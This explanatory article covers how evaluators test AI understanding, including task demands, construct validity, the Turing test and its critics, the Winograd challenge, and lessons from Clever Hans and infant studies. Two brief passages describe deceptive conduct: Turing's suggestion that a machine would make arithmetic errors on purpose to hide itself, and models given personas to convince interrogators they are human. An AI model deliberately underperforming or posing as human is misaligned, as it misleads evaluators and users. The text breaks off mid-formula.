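# Testing whether a developing AI system understands, and the limits of human-style tests

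## What it means to test for understanding

Evaluators of artificial intelligence (AI) often want to know whether a system understands something, such as English grammar or a story character's mistaken belief. They can't observe understanding directly, so they set a task and infer from the score whether the system has the ability, which is roughly how the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes the practice. Many of these tasks come from psychology or school and were designed for people. A system that is small, partly trained or very unlike a person may fail one for reasons that have little to do with the ability being tested, or pass without having that ability.

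A researcher can test in two ways whether a language model, a program that assigns probabilities to text, knows that "every child has studied" is correct English and "every child have studied" is not. The researcher can compare the probabilities the model gives the two sentences, or ask it which is the better English sentence and have it reply "1" or "2". Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, use this pair to illustrate the two methods. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, applied both methods to hundreds of sentence pairs. Models from two openly published families, Pythia and OLMo, scored better when the researchers compared probabilities. When asked directly, the same models picked the right sentence only about half the time, which is chance level. A small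 model can therefore give the correct sentence the higher probability and still answer at chance when asked which sentence is correct, which leaves open whether it knows the grammar.

### Developing systems

Here, a developing system is a model that is small, only partly trained, or still learning the skill under test. Hu and Frank use size and amount of training as stand-ins for development. They compared models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and also tested one model at ten stages of its training. They draw only a limited comparison with childhood and do not claim that a small model is a model of a young child.

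The strongest models of 2026 pass most exams that people take, and GPT-4, a model from 2023, already scored in the top tenth on the American bar exam, as Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) point out in *Machine understanding*. Researchers still disagree about what such scores mean. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, object to treating them as evidence of human-like traits. A law graduate with a high bar score usually also has some experience and flexibility that the exam doesn't test, but nobody can assume the same of GPT-4.

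But a model that passes the bar exam is already fully trained, and in many of the cases where understanding is still in question, the model is at an earlier stage. *Measuring Form and Function in Language Models* (2026) tested models trained on about as much text as a child hears in speech, and found that they lacked the command of "a" and "the" that English-learning children show by the age of two or three. In *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) followed one model's answers to stories about mistaken beliefs as its training went on. The question of understanding also arises for agents, which are systems that act and then adjust to the effects of their actions. In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) judge the evidence about cognition in interacting agents to be sparse.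 A strong model also counts as developing in any skill that has only begun to appear in it.

### What a language model computes

A language model takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every token, a word or piece of a word, that could come next. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) explains that in pretraining, developers adjust the model's parameters over a very large body of text so that it gives more probability to the token that actually follows. The result is a base model, which is trained only to continue text. If given an exam question, it may continue with a second question, because exam papers do that. Most models that the public uses have had further training on instructions paired with good responses, and on human preferences between answers. This training changes the same parameters rather than adding a separate layer to the base model.

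Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. A researcher can load a checkpoint from a tenth of the way through training, test it like any other model, and then repeat exactly the same test on a later one. Psychologists studying a four-year-old cannot go back and test the child at three.

To get the probability of a whole sentence, one multiplies the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given the words before it. Suppose, with invented figures, that after "every child" a model gives "has" a probability of 0.02 and "have" 0.001, and that "studied" gets 0.01 in either case. The products are 0.0002 and 0.00001. Over a long sentence such products become minute, so researchers work with log probabilities, the logarithms of these numbers, which they can add:

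- "has studied": −3.9 + −4.6 = −8.5
- "have studied": −6.9 + −4.6 = −11.5

The sentence with the log probability nearer zero is the more likely one. With natural logarithms, a gap of 3 means that the model rates it about twenty times as likely as the other. Neither value is very informative alone, because any particular sentence is improbable, so the test compares two nearly identical sentences. The model doesn't have to answer a question, so the method works on base models and early checkpoints. It does require access to the model's probabilities, which companies with closed models often withhold.

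### Accounts of understanding

Whether the small model "knows" or "understands" anything depends partly on what those words mean. Philosophers often start from the idea that understanding a thing means seeing how its parts fit together, but their accounts differ beyond that. Chen and colleagues illustrate the differences with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls. LOOK-UP stores a table of measured distances for a finite list of times. EQUATION computes the distance as d = ½gt², where t is the time in seconds and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. On one test, LOOK-UP gets 83% right and EQUATION gets 76%, because the formula ignores air resistance, which affected the measured distances. Which program understands falling objects more deeply?

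Anyone who equates understanding with the test score has to account for LOOK-UP. Most people who tie understanding to ability require success across varied tasks, including tasks unlike those in training. This view has roots in Ludwig Wittgenstein, who identified the meaning of a word with its use. On an extension of that idea, a person understands "bottle" if they can use the word properly in all sorts of situations, whatever is or isn't in their head. A test of understanding in this sense has to cover a wide range of cases. If LOOK-UP's table holds only whole seconds, it has no entry for 2.5 seconds, while EQUATION returns 30.6 metres. It is hard to decide how wide the range should be. Good predictions for stones in a vacuum justify some claim about understanding falling objects, but they don't show whether the system can predict how feathers move in a breeze.

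The philosopher James Woodward grounds understanding in the ability to answer questions of the form "what if things had been different?" To test for this ability, an examiner changes one element of a situation and asks what else would change. For example, an object on the Moon, where gravity is about a sixth as strong, falls about a sixth as far in the same time. This follows from the formula for falling objects but isn't in any table of measurements made on Earth. Woodward's criterion still concerns ability, but it is more demanding than a count of right answers, because a system that has only stored what usually happens will tend to give wrong answers in unusual cases.

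On a third view, understanding depends on what a system has inside it, in particular an internal model whose structure matches the subject matter, which AI researchers call a "world model". Testing for one means examining the system's internals. Van Duijn and colleagues recount the best-known example, in which a small network learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves, without receiving the rules or a picture of the board. Researchers then trained probes, small programs that try to read information out of a network's internal activity, and the probes recovered the position of the pieces. When the researchers altered this internal board, the network's predictions became legal moves for the altered position. This last step is important because a probe can pick up information that the network never uses. *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development*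 (2026) makes the same distinction for systems in training, arguing that what a model produces may differ from what a decoder can recover from its internal state, and that neither establishes which computation the model performs.

A system can score well on a test and still have a poor internal model. Networks trained on taxi rides in Manhattan predicted the next turn almost perfectly, but the street map that researchers reconstructed from those predictions was full of impossible streets. The networks' performance also collapsed when the researchers introduced unusual but valid detours. An accurate internal model may not be enough for understanding either. If a brain scan showed that somebody had encoded Newton's law of gravitation but they kept misapplying it, few teachers would say that person understood it.

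None of this satisfies critics who think that no amount of symbol manipulation can produce meaning. In John Searle's 1980 thought experiment, the Chinese Room, a person who knows no Chinese follows a rule book to produce fluent Chinese replies without understanding them. Some philosophers therefore also require a causal history that connects the system to the things its words refer to. Others reply that people can refer to galaxies they have never seen because they belong to a community that uses the word, and that a model trained on that community's texts may inherit the connection. In a 2022 survey of researchers in language processing, about half agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

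Some accounts of understanding also require consciousness, a requirement philosophers dispute. Chen and colleagues report that earlier discussions tended to dismiss it, while some recent writers treat the conscious experience of imagining as essential. Anyone can learn that the Sun has 1,300,000 times the volume of the Earth, but setting a bowling ball beside a peppercorn seems to give a deeper, or perhaps different, grasp of the fact. However, people often feel they have understood something when they are wrong, so the feeling is a poor guide. A more serious problem is that this account calls for a test of subjective experience, and no such test is widely accepted. A result on a grammar task therefore could not show whether a system understands in this sense. Lin separates functional understanding, the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, from embodied and experiential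 understanding. Disputes over test scores are nearly always about functional understanding, and should be.

### Competence, performance and the parts of a test

In 1965, the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language, from performance, what the speaker does with it on a given occasion. A student who has mastered the material but freezes in the exam has competence but performs badly. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2026) restates the distinction without presupposing a human mind. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets some standard of success on a task, and competence is its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. This definition depends heavily on which conditions count as ideal. Evaluators can reasonably differ over whether worked examples in the prompt,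 or room to write out intermediate steps, are fair conditions or help.

Not everyone thinks the distinction between competence and performance applies to language models. The linguist Roni Katzir argued in 2023 that their behaviour directly reflects their competence, because a person who stumbles over a sentence can recover with more time, whereas extra time and resources do not help a model. Hu and Levy answer that the distinction applies naturally to the gap between the probabilities a model gives to sentences and its replies to questions about them. Katzir's claim about time now looks wrong, at least for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Millière and Rathkopf cite work from 2025 in which the same model did better on hard mathematics and science problems when researchers let it write for longer.

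A task demand is something a test requires that is not part of the ability it is meant to measure. Hu and Frank explain this with arithmetic. Larger numbers make the arithmetic itself harder, which is fair in a test of arithmetic. But turning the sum into a story about passengers on a bus adds reading, so a child who adds well but reads badly will get it wrong. Millière and Rathkopf count a requirement as a task demand only if it lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the ability being tested. They think the question "which sentence is better?" meets both conditions, since a system could keep track of singular and plural without being able to judge sentences.

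Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it claims to measure. A written test on road signs is a valid test of whether a learner driver knows the signs but a poor test of whether they can park. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the concept in 1955 for qualities that nobody can measure directly. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) reports a review of standard AI tests, or benchmarks, by Bean and colleagues. More than half of the benchmarks used a contested definition of the ability or none at all, and somewhat under half came with no argument or evidence for their validity. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared how 56 benchmarks rank models. The rankings from one test of social bias agreed more closely with those from reasoning tests than with those from other bias tests, so it may be measuring reasoning. In *On Evaluating Cognitive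 Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that an exam that is valid for people may not be valid for a machine, because it may rest on assumptions that fail when the test-taker can memorise enormous amounts.

A control condition is a changed version of a test that rules out another explanation of the result. An owner who believes her dog knows the word "walk" can say "Tuesday" in the same cheerful voice, with the lead in her hand, and see whether the dog still runs to the door. The grammar puzzle also needs a control, since a model might favour "every child has studied" merely because it gives "has" a higher probability in most places. The pair "the children have studied" and "the children has studied" reverses the correct answer, so a model with a blanket preference for "has" would get it wrong.

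### Four combinations

A system either has an ability or lacks it, and either passes or fails a given test. All four combinations are familiar from school.

| | Passes the test | Fails the test |
|---|---|---|
| **Has the ability** | A student who knows the subject does well | A student who knows the subject freezes, or misreads the question |
| **Lacks the ability** | A student who knows nothing copies from a neighbour | A student who knows nothing does badly |

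A score shows whether a system passed a test, but the evaluator wants to know whether it understands. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that passing a single test does not establish a capacity, and failing one does not prove its absence. Control conditions help identify systems that pass without understanding, and tests with fewer task demands help identify systems that understand but would otherwise fail.

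*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) defines anthropomorphism as attributing human-like properties to non-human things. This error leads people to accept a pass too readily, and it has received a great deal of critical attention. Millière and Rathkopf argue that the opposite error, which they call anthropocentric bias, has received very little. People make this error when they hold a system to human standards without justifying those standards, and one result is that they take every failure at face value. This seems a fair description of the field, although it gives no reason to believe that any particular failure is misleading.

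The table is a simplification, since understanding comes in degrees and a developing system may be partway between the rows. It also works only if the evaluator has specified which ability is being tested, and this matters most in the grammar puzzle. If the ability is keeping track of singular and plural, a score of one half on the spoken-style question is nearly worthless as evidence, because a model that knew the grammar but couldn't handle the question would score the same as a model with no grammar. The probabilities do distinguish those two models, provided that the reversed pair also comes out right. If the ability is judging sentences on request, the small model does not have it yet.

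## The Turing test and the objection that it only detects human-like minds

The best-known test of whether a machine can think is a typed conversation. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing called the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and proposed a game in its place. A man and a woman sit out of sight while an interrogator exchanges typed messages with both and tries to work out which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would guess wrong as often. In the version now called the Turing test, the interrogator usually has to tell a machine from a person.

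Typing hides the machine's body and voice but lets the interrogator ask about almost any subject. Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet, a chess problem and the sum of 34957 and 70764. The witness takes about thirty seconds to do the sum and answers 105621, which is 100 too low. The error may be deliberate, because Turing later writes that a machine programmed for the game would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose so that its accuracy didn't give it away.

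People often give the pass mark for the Turing test as fooling 30% of interrogators in five minutes. This figure comes from Turing's forecast that, in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this forecast was separate from the criterion for passing.

Turing also responded to the suspicion that the machine might only be parroting. He noted that oral examiners already use a two-person version of the game to find out whether a student understands something or has learnt it by heart. In his example, an examiner asks whether "a winter's day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in a love sonnet. The witness replies that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. When the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, the witness explains that the phrase means a typical one.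 The examiner's questions are close to the "what if things had been different?" questions that Woodward's account of understanding calls for.

### Turing's own objection

Turing noticed that the game might be unfair to machines. A man pretending to be a machine would do badly, because his slow and inaccurate arithmetic would expose him, yet nobody would conclude that he couldn't think. Similarly, a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is "very different from what a man does", and fail for that reason. Turing called this a very strong objection. He replied only that the objection need not trouble anyone if some machine does play the game well.

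In his reply, Turing treats passing the test as sufficient for thinking but not necessary, so anything that passes does think, but something could think and still fail. That was enough for his purpose, since he was asking whether any imaginable computer would do well. It doesn't help someone decide whether an actual machine that failed the test can think.

### Testing a child machine

Turing's own plan would have produced many such failures. He estimated that sixty people might need fifty years to program an adult mind by hand, so he suggested programming something like a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets. Researchers would teach one child machine, see how well it learned, then change the design and try again. Turing had taught one such machine a few things, but he considered his teaching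 method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

The imitation game would be useless for judging these early child machines. Nearly all of them would lose nearly every round, so an examiner could not use the scores to tell which designs were promising. Turing's phrase "see how well it learns" suggests a better measure, in which two machines are given the same lessons and compared on how much they improve, but he did not work this out. The examiner would need tasks that a beginner can partly do. Some questions would also have to cover material outside the lessons, or a machine that only memorised answers would seem to have learned the most.

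Turing recognized that teaching would have to be adapted to the machine. A machine without legs could not go out to fill the coal scuttle, but he thought it could still be educated. He cited Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, as evidence that some form of two-way communication is enough. Tests must be adapted too, because a machine without legs may understand a request to fetch coal even though it cannot carry it out. Some researchers now replace conversation with tasks from animal psychology.

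### French's seagull test

In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, the psychologist Robert French (1990) based his case against the test on a difficulty Turing had set aside, that it may detect only human-like minds. French agreed that any machine that passed would be intelligent, but he argued that only something that had lived a human life could pass. He concluded that the test was nearly useless for studying intelligence in general.

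He imagines a Nordic island where seagulls are the only flying animals and two philosophers are trying to define flight. They reject moving through the air, because a thrown pebble does that, and having wings and feathers, because penguins have both. They settle for a test. They watch two radar screens, one tracking a real seagull and the other an inventor's machine, and certify that the machine flies only if they can never tell which is which. The test correctly excludes bullets and soap bubbles, but it would also exclude helicopters, jets, bats, hummingbirds and perhaps even seagulls from another island.

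French thought an interrogator could detect a non-human mind with what he called subcognitive questions, which reveal unconscious associations between ideas. For example, people recognise "butter" as a word faster after reading "bread" than after reading "dog". The interrogator could time a group of people on this task the day before the test, then time both candidates and see whose results were closer to the group's average. The interrogator could also ask the candidates to rate how plausible "Flugblogs" is as the name of a breakfast cereal, or "Flugly" as a child's name for a teddy bear. Most English speakers would find the first name awful and the second rather sweet, perhaps because "Flugly" brings to mind "cuddly" and the Ugly Duckling.

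The argument has five premises:

1. An interrogator may poll people beforehand and identify as human the candidate whose answers are closer to the average.
2. Those answers depend on associations that people build up over a lifetime, with human bodies and in a particular culture.
3. In practice, a machine could acquire the associations only by living such a life.
4. Nobody can ban these questions without also banning most questions that bear on intelligence.
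5. Intelligence does not require specifically human associations.

The first four claims imply that a machine without a human life will fail the Turing test. Given the fifth, its failure is not evidence that it lacks intelligence. French imagines a person whose eyes are on their knees. Cycling, crawling and wearing long trousers would be different for this person, and enough questions would reveal the difference. Yet nobody thinks the position of the eyes matters to intelligence.

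Critics may want the questions disallowed as unfair, but French answers that they cannot be separated from ordinary ones. For example, "Rate dry leaves as hiding places" uses everyday words and tests how somebody sorts things into categories, which any test of intelligence should cover. Allowing only questions like "What is the capital of France?" would exclude the abilities of most interest.

Turing never treated failure as proof of anything, and French's islanders likewise admit that a machine that fails their test may still fly. But they will never certify a helicopter, so their test is of little use to someone who invents one. French also objects that the Turing test ignores degrees of intelligence. He ranks spiders below sparrows, sparrows below dogs, and dogs below monkeys and eight-year-old children, and a machine at any of these levels would fail. This seems to be his most damaging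 point for anybody assessing a child machine. In 2000 he restated his view in *Peeking Behind the Screen*, calling the test "too hard and too anthropocentric".

The premise that only a human life could supply the associations now looks weakest. Turney (2001), in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, tried to get them from text with a search engine that covered about 350 million web pages. To rate "Flugly" as a name for a teddy bear, he took the pages containing "teddy" and "bear" and calculated the share that had a word beginning with "Flu" near "bear". He did much the same for an accountant in a film and a glamorous actress, and he fixed the method before running any search. He found matches on 421 of 508,833 pages for the bear, 4 of 21,682 for the accountant and 1 of 12,216 for the actress. On a ten-point scale these became 10, 2 and 1, which is the order French expected. This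 is thin evidence, since the actress's score rests on a single page, but it suggests how a machine with no body could pick up associations from what people write. Turney still agreed with French that the test is too hard for a mind unlike ours.

### Passing without understanding

The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block raised the opposite objection by describing systems that would pass the test without understanding anything. In Searle's Chinese Room, a person answers in Chinese by following a rule book. The person does everything that a computer running those rules as a program would do, but still understands no Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. According to the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, Searle was opposing the beliefs that the mind is a computer program, that the brain is irrelevant, and that the Turing test is decisive.

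The best-known reply to Searle's Chinese room argument is that the person is only one part of the system, and the whole system, including the rules, may understand Chinese. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rules and do all the work in their head, and would still not understand. His critics reply that this shows only that the person is unaware of any understanding, and that the memorised rules might still produce it. The two sides disagree about whether a system can understand something that the part carrying out its instructions does not, and no test score will settle that. Searle's argument applies equally to every test of behaviour, so it is no reason for an evaluator to prefer one test to another.

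Block's example, from 1981, is simpler. Programmers write out in advance every sensible conversation of up to, say, an hour. Each time the interrogator types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. Turing had considered a cruder device, a recording of someone reading a sonnet, and expected follow-up questions to expose it. They would not expose Block's machine, because its programmers have written an answer to each one. The machine is a version of the LOOK-UP program, with conversations in place of falling objects.

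Nobody could build Block's machine, which looks up its replies in a stored list. If the interrogator had only 1,000 sensible remarks to choose from at each of 20 turns, the machine would need replies for 10⁶⁰ conversations, far more than there are atoms in the Earth. Block needed only a possible counterexample, because he was attacking the idea that intelligence consists in producing sensible behaviour. But a real machine that passes the test must be producing its replies in some other way, so an evaluator may still be able to treat its success as good evidence of intelligence.

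Together, French's and Block's arguments imply that passing the Turing test is neither necessary nor sufficient for intelligence, whatever one thinks of the Chinese Room. Imitation games between people also support French's claim that passing isn't necessary. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, cite earlier research in which Finnish Somalis who had grown up in Finland found it hard to pass as majority Finns. That difficulty doesn't suggest that they were less intelligent.

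### The Winograd schema challenge

In the early 2010s the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a replacement test that required no deception and was easy to mark. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) tell its history in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. The test consists of sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large", each followed by a question such as "What is too large?" Changing "large" to "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. This pairing acts as a control, since a rule such as "choose the nearest noun" gets one sentence right and the other wrong. Levesque also excluded sentences that word associations could solve, such as one asking whether a racecar or a school bus was going "fast". People find the questions easy, apparently because they know how objects fit into containers.

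The best of six programs in a 2016 contest scored 58%. By May 2019 a language model had reached 72.5% on the standard set of 273 questions, and by November another had reached 90.1%. Kocijan, Davis and their co-authors, two of whom had helped to create the challenge, concluded that it had not been an adequate test of common sense. They cite an analysis by Elazar and colleagues, who attributed the high scores to lenient scoring, leftover clues in the questions and knowledge gained from the training text. When Elazar's team corrected for these, scores fell considerably. Their analysis covered only models trained specially on such questions, so it doesn't show how later general-purpose models find the answers.

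The designers assumed that a machine would need common sense to work out what "it" refers to, because people use common sense to do so. In 2011, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned one of them that engineers would find clever tricks for this one kind of sentence. Kocijan and colleagues base their verdict partly on mistakes models made in 2022, and much of that evidence is now out of date. Their criticism of the test still holds, because even a model with excellent common sense would not prove it by answering these questions.

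### How models came to pass the Turing test

For decades, programs did badly at Turing's game. The Loebner Prize, an annual contest held from 1991 to 2019, offered a silver medal to any chatbot that fooled half the judges, but none earned it (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025, *A Rigorous Turing Test*). In 2014 the organisers of another contest announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed, but they had used Turing's forecast as the pass mark. The chatbot also posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which gave judges a reason to excuse its mistakes.

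Language models changed this. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), each interrogator talked for five minutes to one witness, either a person or a program. Interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports a test with 126 students and 158 online workers that compared programs directly with real people, which is harder for a machine. Interrogators chatted with a person and a program side by side for up to five minutes and then decided which was the human. Some models received only a brief instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also received the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), adds a 15-minute experiment.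 The table shows how often interrogators chose the program as the human.

| System | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | 23% | 17% |
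| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | not tested |

Interrogators guessing at random would have picked each program as the human half the time. The actual interrogators picked ELIZA much less often than that, so they were not all guessing, and they picked GPT-4.5 with its persona significantly more often than the real person.

Temtsin and colleagues got a different result. They set no time limit, and only one participant in 37 games mistook GPT-4-Turbo for the human. They suspect that short games explain the earlier passes. The 15-minute results weaken that explanation but don't rule it out. Another possible explanation is that GPT-4-Turbo is older than the models that passed. Segersven and Henttonen expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail in Finnish, but 17 of the 36 judges identified it correctly, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. The sample is small, and the study did not include a weak program like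 ELIZA to check whether the judges could detect a machine at all. Speech may still be harder to fake. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people judging spoken dialogues were right about 73% of the time.

The passes did not settle the argument about understanding, partly because few interrogators tested for it. Jones and Bergen found small talk in 61% of games and questions about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Interrogators chose ELIZA as the human about as often as GPT-4o, and some chose ELIZA because they thought an AI would not be so rude. A test that scores those two programs about equally is not measuring understanding. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness.

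The results for French's argument are mixed. He expected a machine's lack of human experience to expose it, but questions about human experience were among the least effective that interrogators asked, probably because models train on so much writing about subjects such as love and weather. None of these interrogators used his stricter procedure of polling people beforehand and comparing average ratings. Segersven and Henttonen also mention a test among rock climbers in which a model knew the slang and the facts but could not talk convincingly about fear.

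The experiments support his main point, that a machine can fail for reasons unrelated to intelligence. Among the students, GPT-4.5 failed without the persona and passed with it, though its parameters were the same. Interrogators were also especially accurate when they picked a witness as human because the witness didn't know something, so a model could lose a round by knowing too much.

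## How tests of animals and infants have misled in both directions

Psychologists who study animals and babies cannot hold a typed conversation with their subjects, so they have to infer what a subject understands from where it looks, reaches or walks. They have credited subjects with abilities that weren't there and missed some that probably were. In *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems*, Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz want AI researchers to learn from this history. They use a horse as an example of too much credit and dogs as an example of too little. The horse's case is settled, but researchers still argue about the dogs.

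### Clever Hans

In Germany in the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans answered sums by tapping a hoof. He also appeared to read clocks, recognise playing cards and identify the composer of a piece of music. Some people suspected his owner, Wilhelm von Osten, of secretly signalling to him, but Hans could still answer when von Osten was away. An inquiry in 1904 concluded that his abilities were genuine.

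*On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* recounts that the psychologist Oskar Pfungst then tested Hans with questioners who did not know the answer. Hans got it wrong, so he must have been getting the answer from the questioner. He also got it wrong when he couldn't see the questioner's face, so he must have been using his eyes. Hans kept tapping until he saw a slight change in the questioner's expression. Pfungst could not suppress these changes in his own expression even when he tried.

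Sending the owner away was a reasonable control for fraud, but it did not test for cues that any questioner who knew the answer would give unintentionally. Pfungst's results don't strictly prove that a horse can't add, but they remove all the evidence that Hans could. Hans had every reason to use arithmetic, if he knew any, once he could no longer see the questioner's face.

### Matching and counting

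An animal can also get the right answer by itself, but not in the way the experimenter thinks. In a study Farrer published in 1967, chimpanzees saw a picture and, after a short delay, had to pick the same picture from several. They were soon right more than 90% of the time. A person would do this by looking for the picture that matches. According to *Position: Principles of Animal Cognition for LLM Evaluations*, by Rane and colleagues, further controls revealed that the chimpanzees had instead learned 17 separate rules about which choice to make in which situation. They were closer to the LOOK-UP program, with its stored table of falling objects, than to EQUATION.

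Farrer's task didn't require chimpanzees to match, because learning 17 rules was enough, so the result doesn't show that they can't. *In what sense are dogs special?* (Lea and Osthaus, 2018) reports that chimpanzees seem to judge same and different spontaneously, even with things they haven't seen before. Pigeons given a similar task memorised the answers when there were 24 pictures, but switched to a general rule with much larger sets of up to 768. So the number of training examples can affect which method an animal learns, even if the task looks the same.

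Elizabeth Brannon and Herbert Terrace faced the same difficulty when they tested whether macaque monkeys could tell how many items a picture contained. Suppose a monkey has to tell three dots from four. If all the dots are the same size, four dots cover more of the screen, and the monkey can go by the total area. The experimenter can shrink the dots in the larger group until both groups cover the same area, but then the picture with more dots always has smaller ones, and the monkey can go by the size of a single dot. The experimenter can next vary the sizes at random. The dot areas in this table are invented to show the steps.

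| Type of picture | Three dots | Four dots | Shortcut that still works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal dots | 1 cm² each, 3 cm² in all | 1 cm² each, 4 cm² in all | Total area |
| Equal total area | 4 cm² each, 12 cm² in all | 3 cm² each, 12 cm² in all | Size of one dot |
| Random sizes | 1, 2 and 6 cm², 9 cm² in all | 1, 1, 2 and 3 cm², 7 cm² in all | Neither, over many pictures |

Brannon and Terrace used seven types of picture, each chosen to block some way of succeeding without number. A monkey that relied on total area would do very well on the first type and no better than chance on the second. An average could hide this pattern, so the experimenter has to look at the score for each type separately. Brannon and Terrace also tested the monkeys on new numbers. After learning to touch pictures of one to four items in order, the monkeys could put pictures of five to nine items in order without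 having been trained on them.

### Infants who seemed to prefer helpers

Controls like these only rule out explanations that somebody has thought of. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin and colleagues published an experiment in which babies, some only six months old, watched a wooden circle with googly eyes try and fail to climb a hill. In one scene a triangle pushed it up from below, and in another a square pushed it back down. When the experimenters then encouraged the babies to choose one of the two shapes, nearly all reached for the helpful triangle.

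Hamlin's team had considered simpler explanations, such as that babies might like upward movement better than downward movement. The babies showed no clear preference in control scenes designed to test such possibilities, and the team concluded that babies judge others by how they treat third parties.

Damian Scarf and colleagues noticed something else in the helping scene, which was that the circle bounced up and down when it reached the top. It never bounced in the hindering scene. In 2012 they rebuilt the puppet show and moved the bounce around:

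- If the circle bounced only after being helped, babies tended to choose the helper.
- If it bounced only after being hindered, they tended to choose the hinderer.
- If it bounced in both scenes, they split about evenly.

Hamlin replied in 2015 with further experiments, suggesting that small differences in Scarf's version might have stopped babies from seeing that the circle was trying to get up the hill. Without seeing that, they would have no reason to see the triangle as helping. In 2024 a group of 37 laboratories repeated the original study with many more babies and found no significant difference between how often they chose the helper and the hinderer.

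The original result is now very weak evidence that babies prefer the helper. Babies might still be able to tell helping from hindering but not care which toy they pick up. The bounce may explain the 2007 result, but a large study that finds no preference for the helper does not by itself confirm that explanation.

### Covered toys and impossible events

The best-known case in which a test may have hidden an ability also involves babies. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget found that when he covered an attractive toy with a cloth, babies under about nine months did not try to get it back, although they could lift a cloth and grasp a toy. He concluded that they lacked object permanence, the understanding that things still exist when they are out of sight.

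Piaget knew of behaviour that seemed to contradict his view. From about four months, a baby who loses sight of a moving object will look further along its path. He thought the baby was only continuing an action it had begun. Older babies persuaded him because, when reaching for a lost ball didn't work, they tried something else, such as pulling a cushion aside or feeling behind it.

But getting a toy from under a cloth takes two actions in sequence, the first done only to make the second possible. Piaget himself observed this skill beginning at around nine months, so a younger baby could know exactly where the toy was and still not retrieve it. Another psychologist, Thomas Bower, tried to avoid this problem by turning out the lights instead of covering the toy. Five-month-olds reached for it in the dark, but they might just have been finishing a reach they started while the lights were on.

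Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985), in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, devised a test in which babies only had to look. Twenty-one babies watched a wooden screen swing up from the floor, over and down the other side, and back again, like a drawbridge. The experimenters repeated this until the babies lost interest, a procedure called habituation. They then stood a yellow box behind the screen and showed two events:

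- **Possible:** the screen rose until it hid the box, stopped against it after turning 120 degrees, and came back.
- **Impossible:** the screen rose until it hid the box, carried on through the full 180 degrees as if the box had gone, and came back to reveal the box standing where it was before.

The experimenters made the second event look real by using a one-way mirror to switch, unseen, between two stages that were identical except that only one held a box. The parents, who held the babies on their laps, wore glasses that blocked their view, so they couldn't give the babies the kind of cues that Clever Hans got.

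The babies had already grown tired of the full swing, so a baby who had forgotten the box should have looked longer at the shorter swing, which was new. Instead, the babies looked longer at the full one. They might have found a bigger movement more interesting, so Baillargeon and colleagues ran a control with the box beside the screen, out of its way. In that setup, the babies did not prefer the full swing. The researchers concluded that five-month-olds know that a hidden object still exists and that one solid object cannot pass through another.

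Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, questioned the assumption that babies who have been shown something repeatedly will prefer a change. Babies often prefer to keep looking at something they haven't finished taking in. If these babies were still taking in the full swing, they would look longer at the impossible event even without noticing that it was impossible.

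Their model makes the problem easy to see. Let L be how long a baby generally looks, B the effect of a change in whether a box is there, S the effect of a change in how far the screen swings, and P the effect of impossibility. Each effect is added if it applies and subtracted if it doesn't. For babies who first watched the full swing with no box, the predicted looking times are:

- impossible event: L + B − S + P
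- possible event: L + B + S − P

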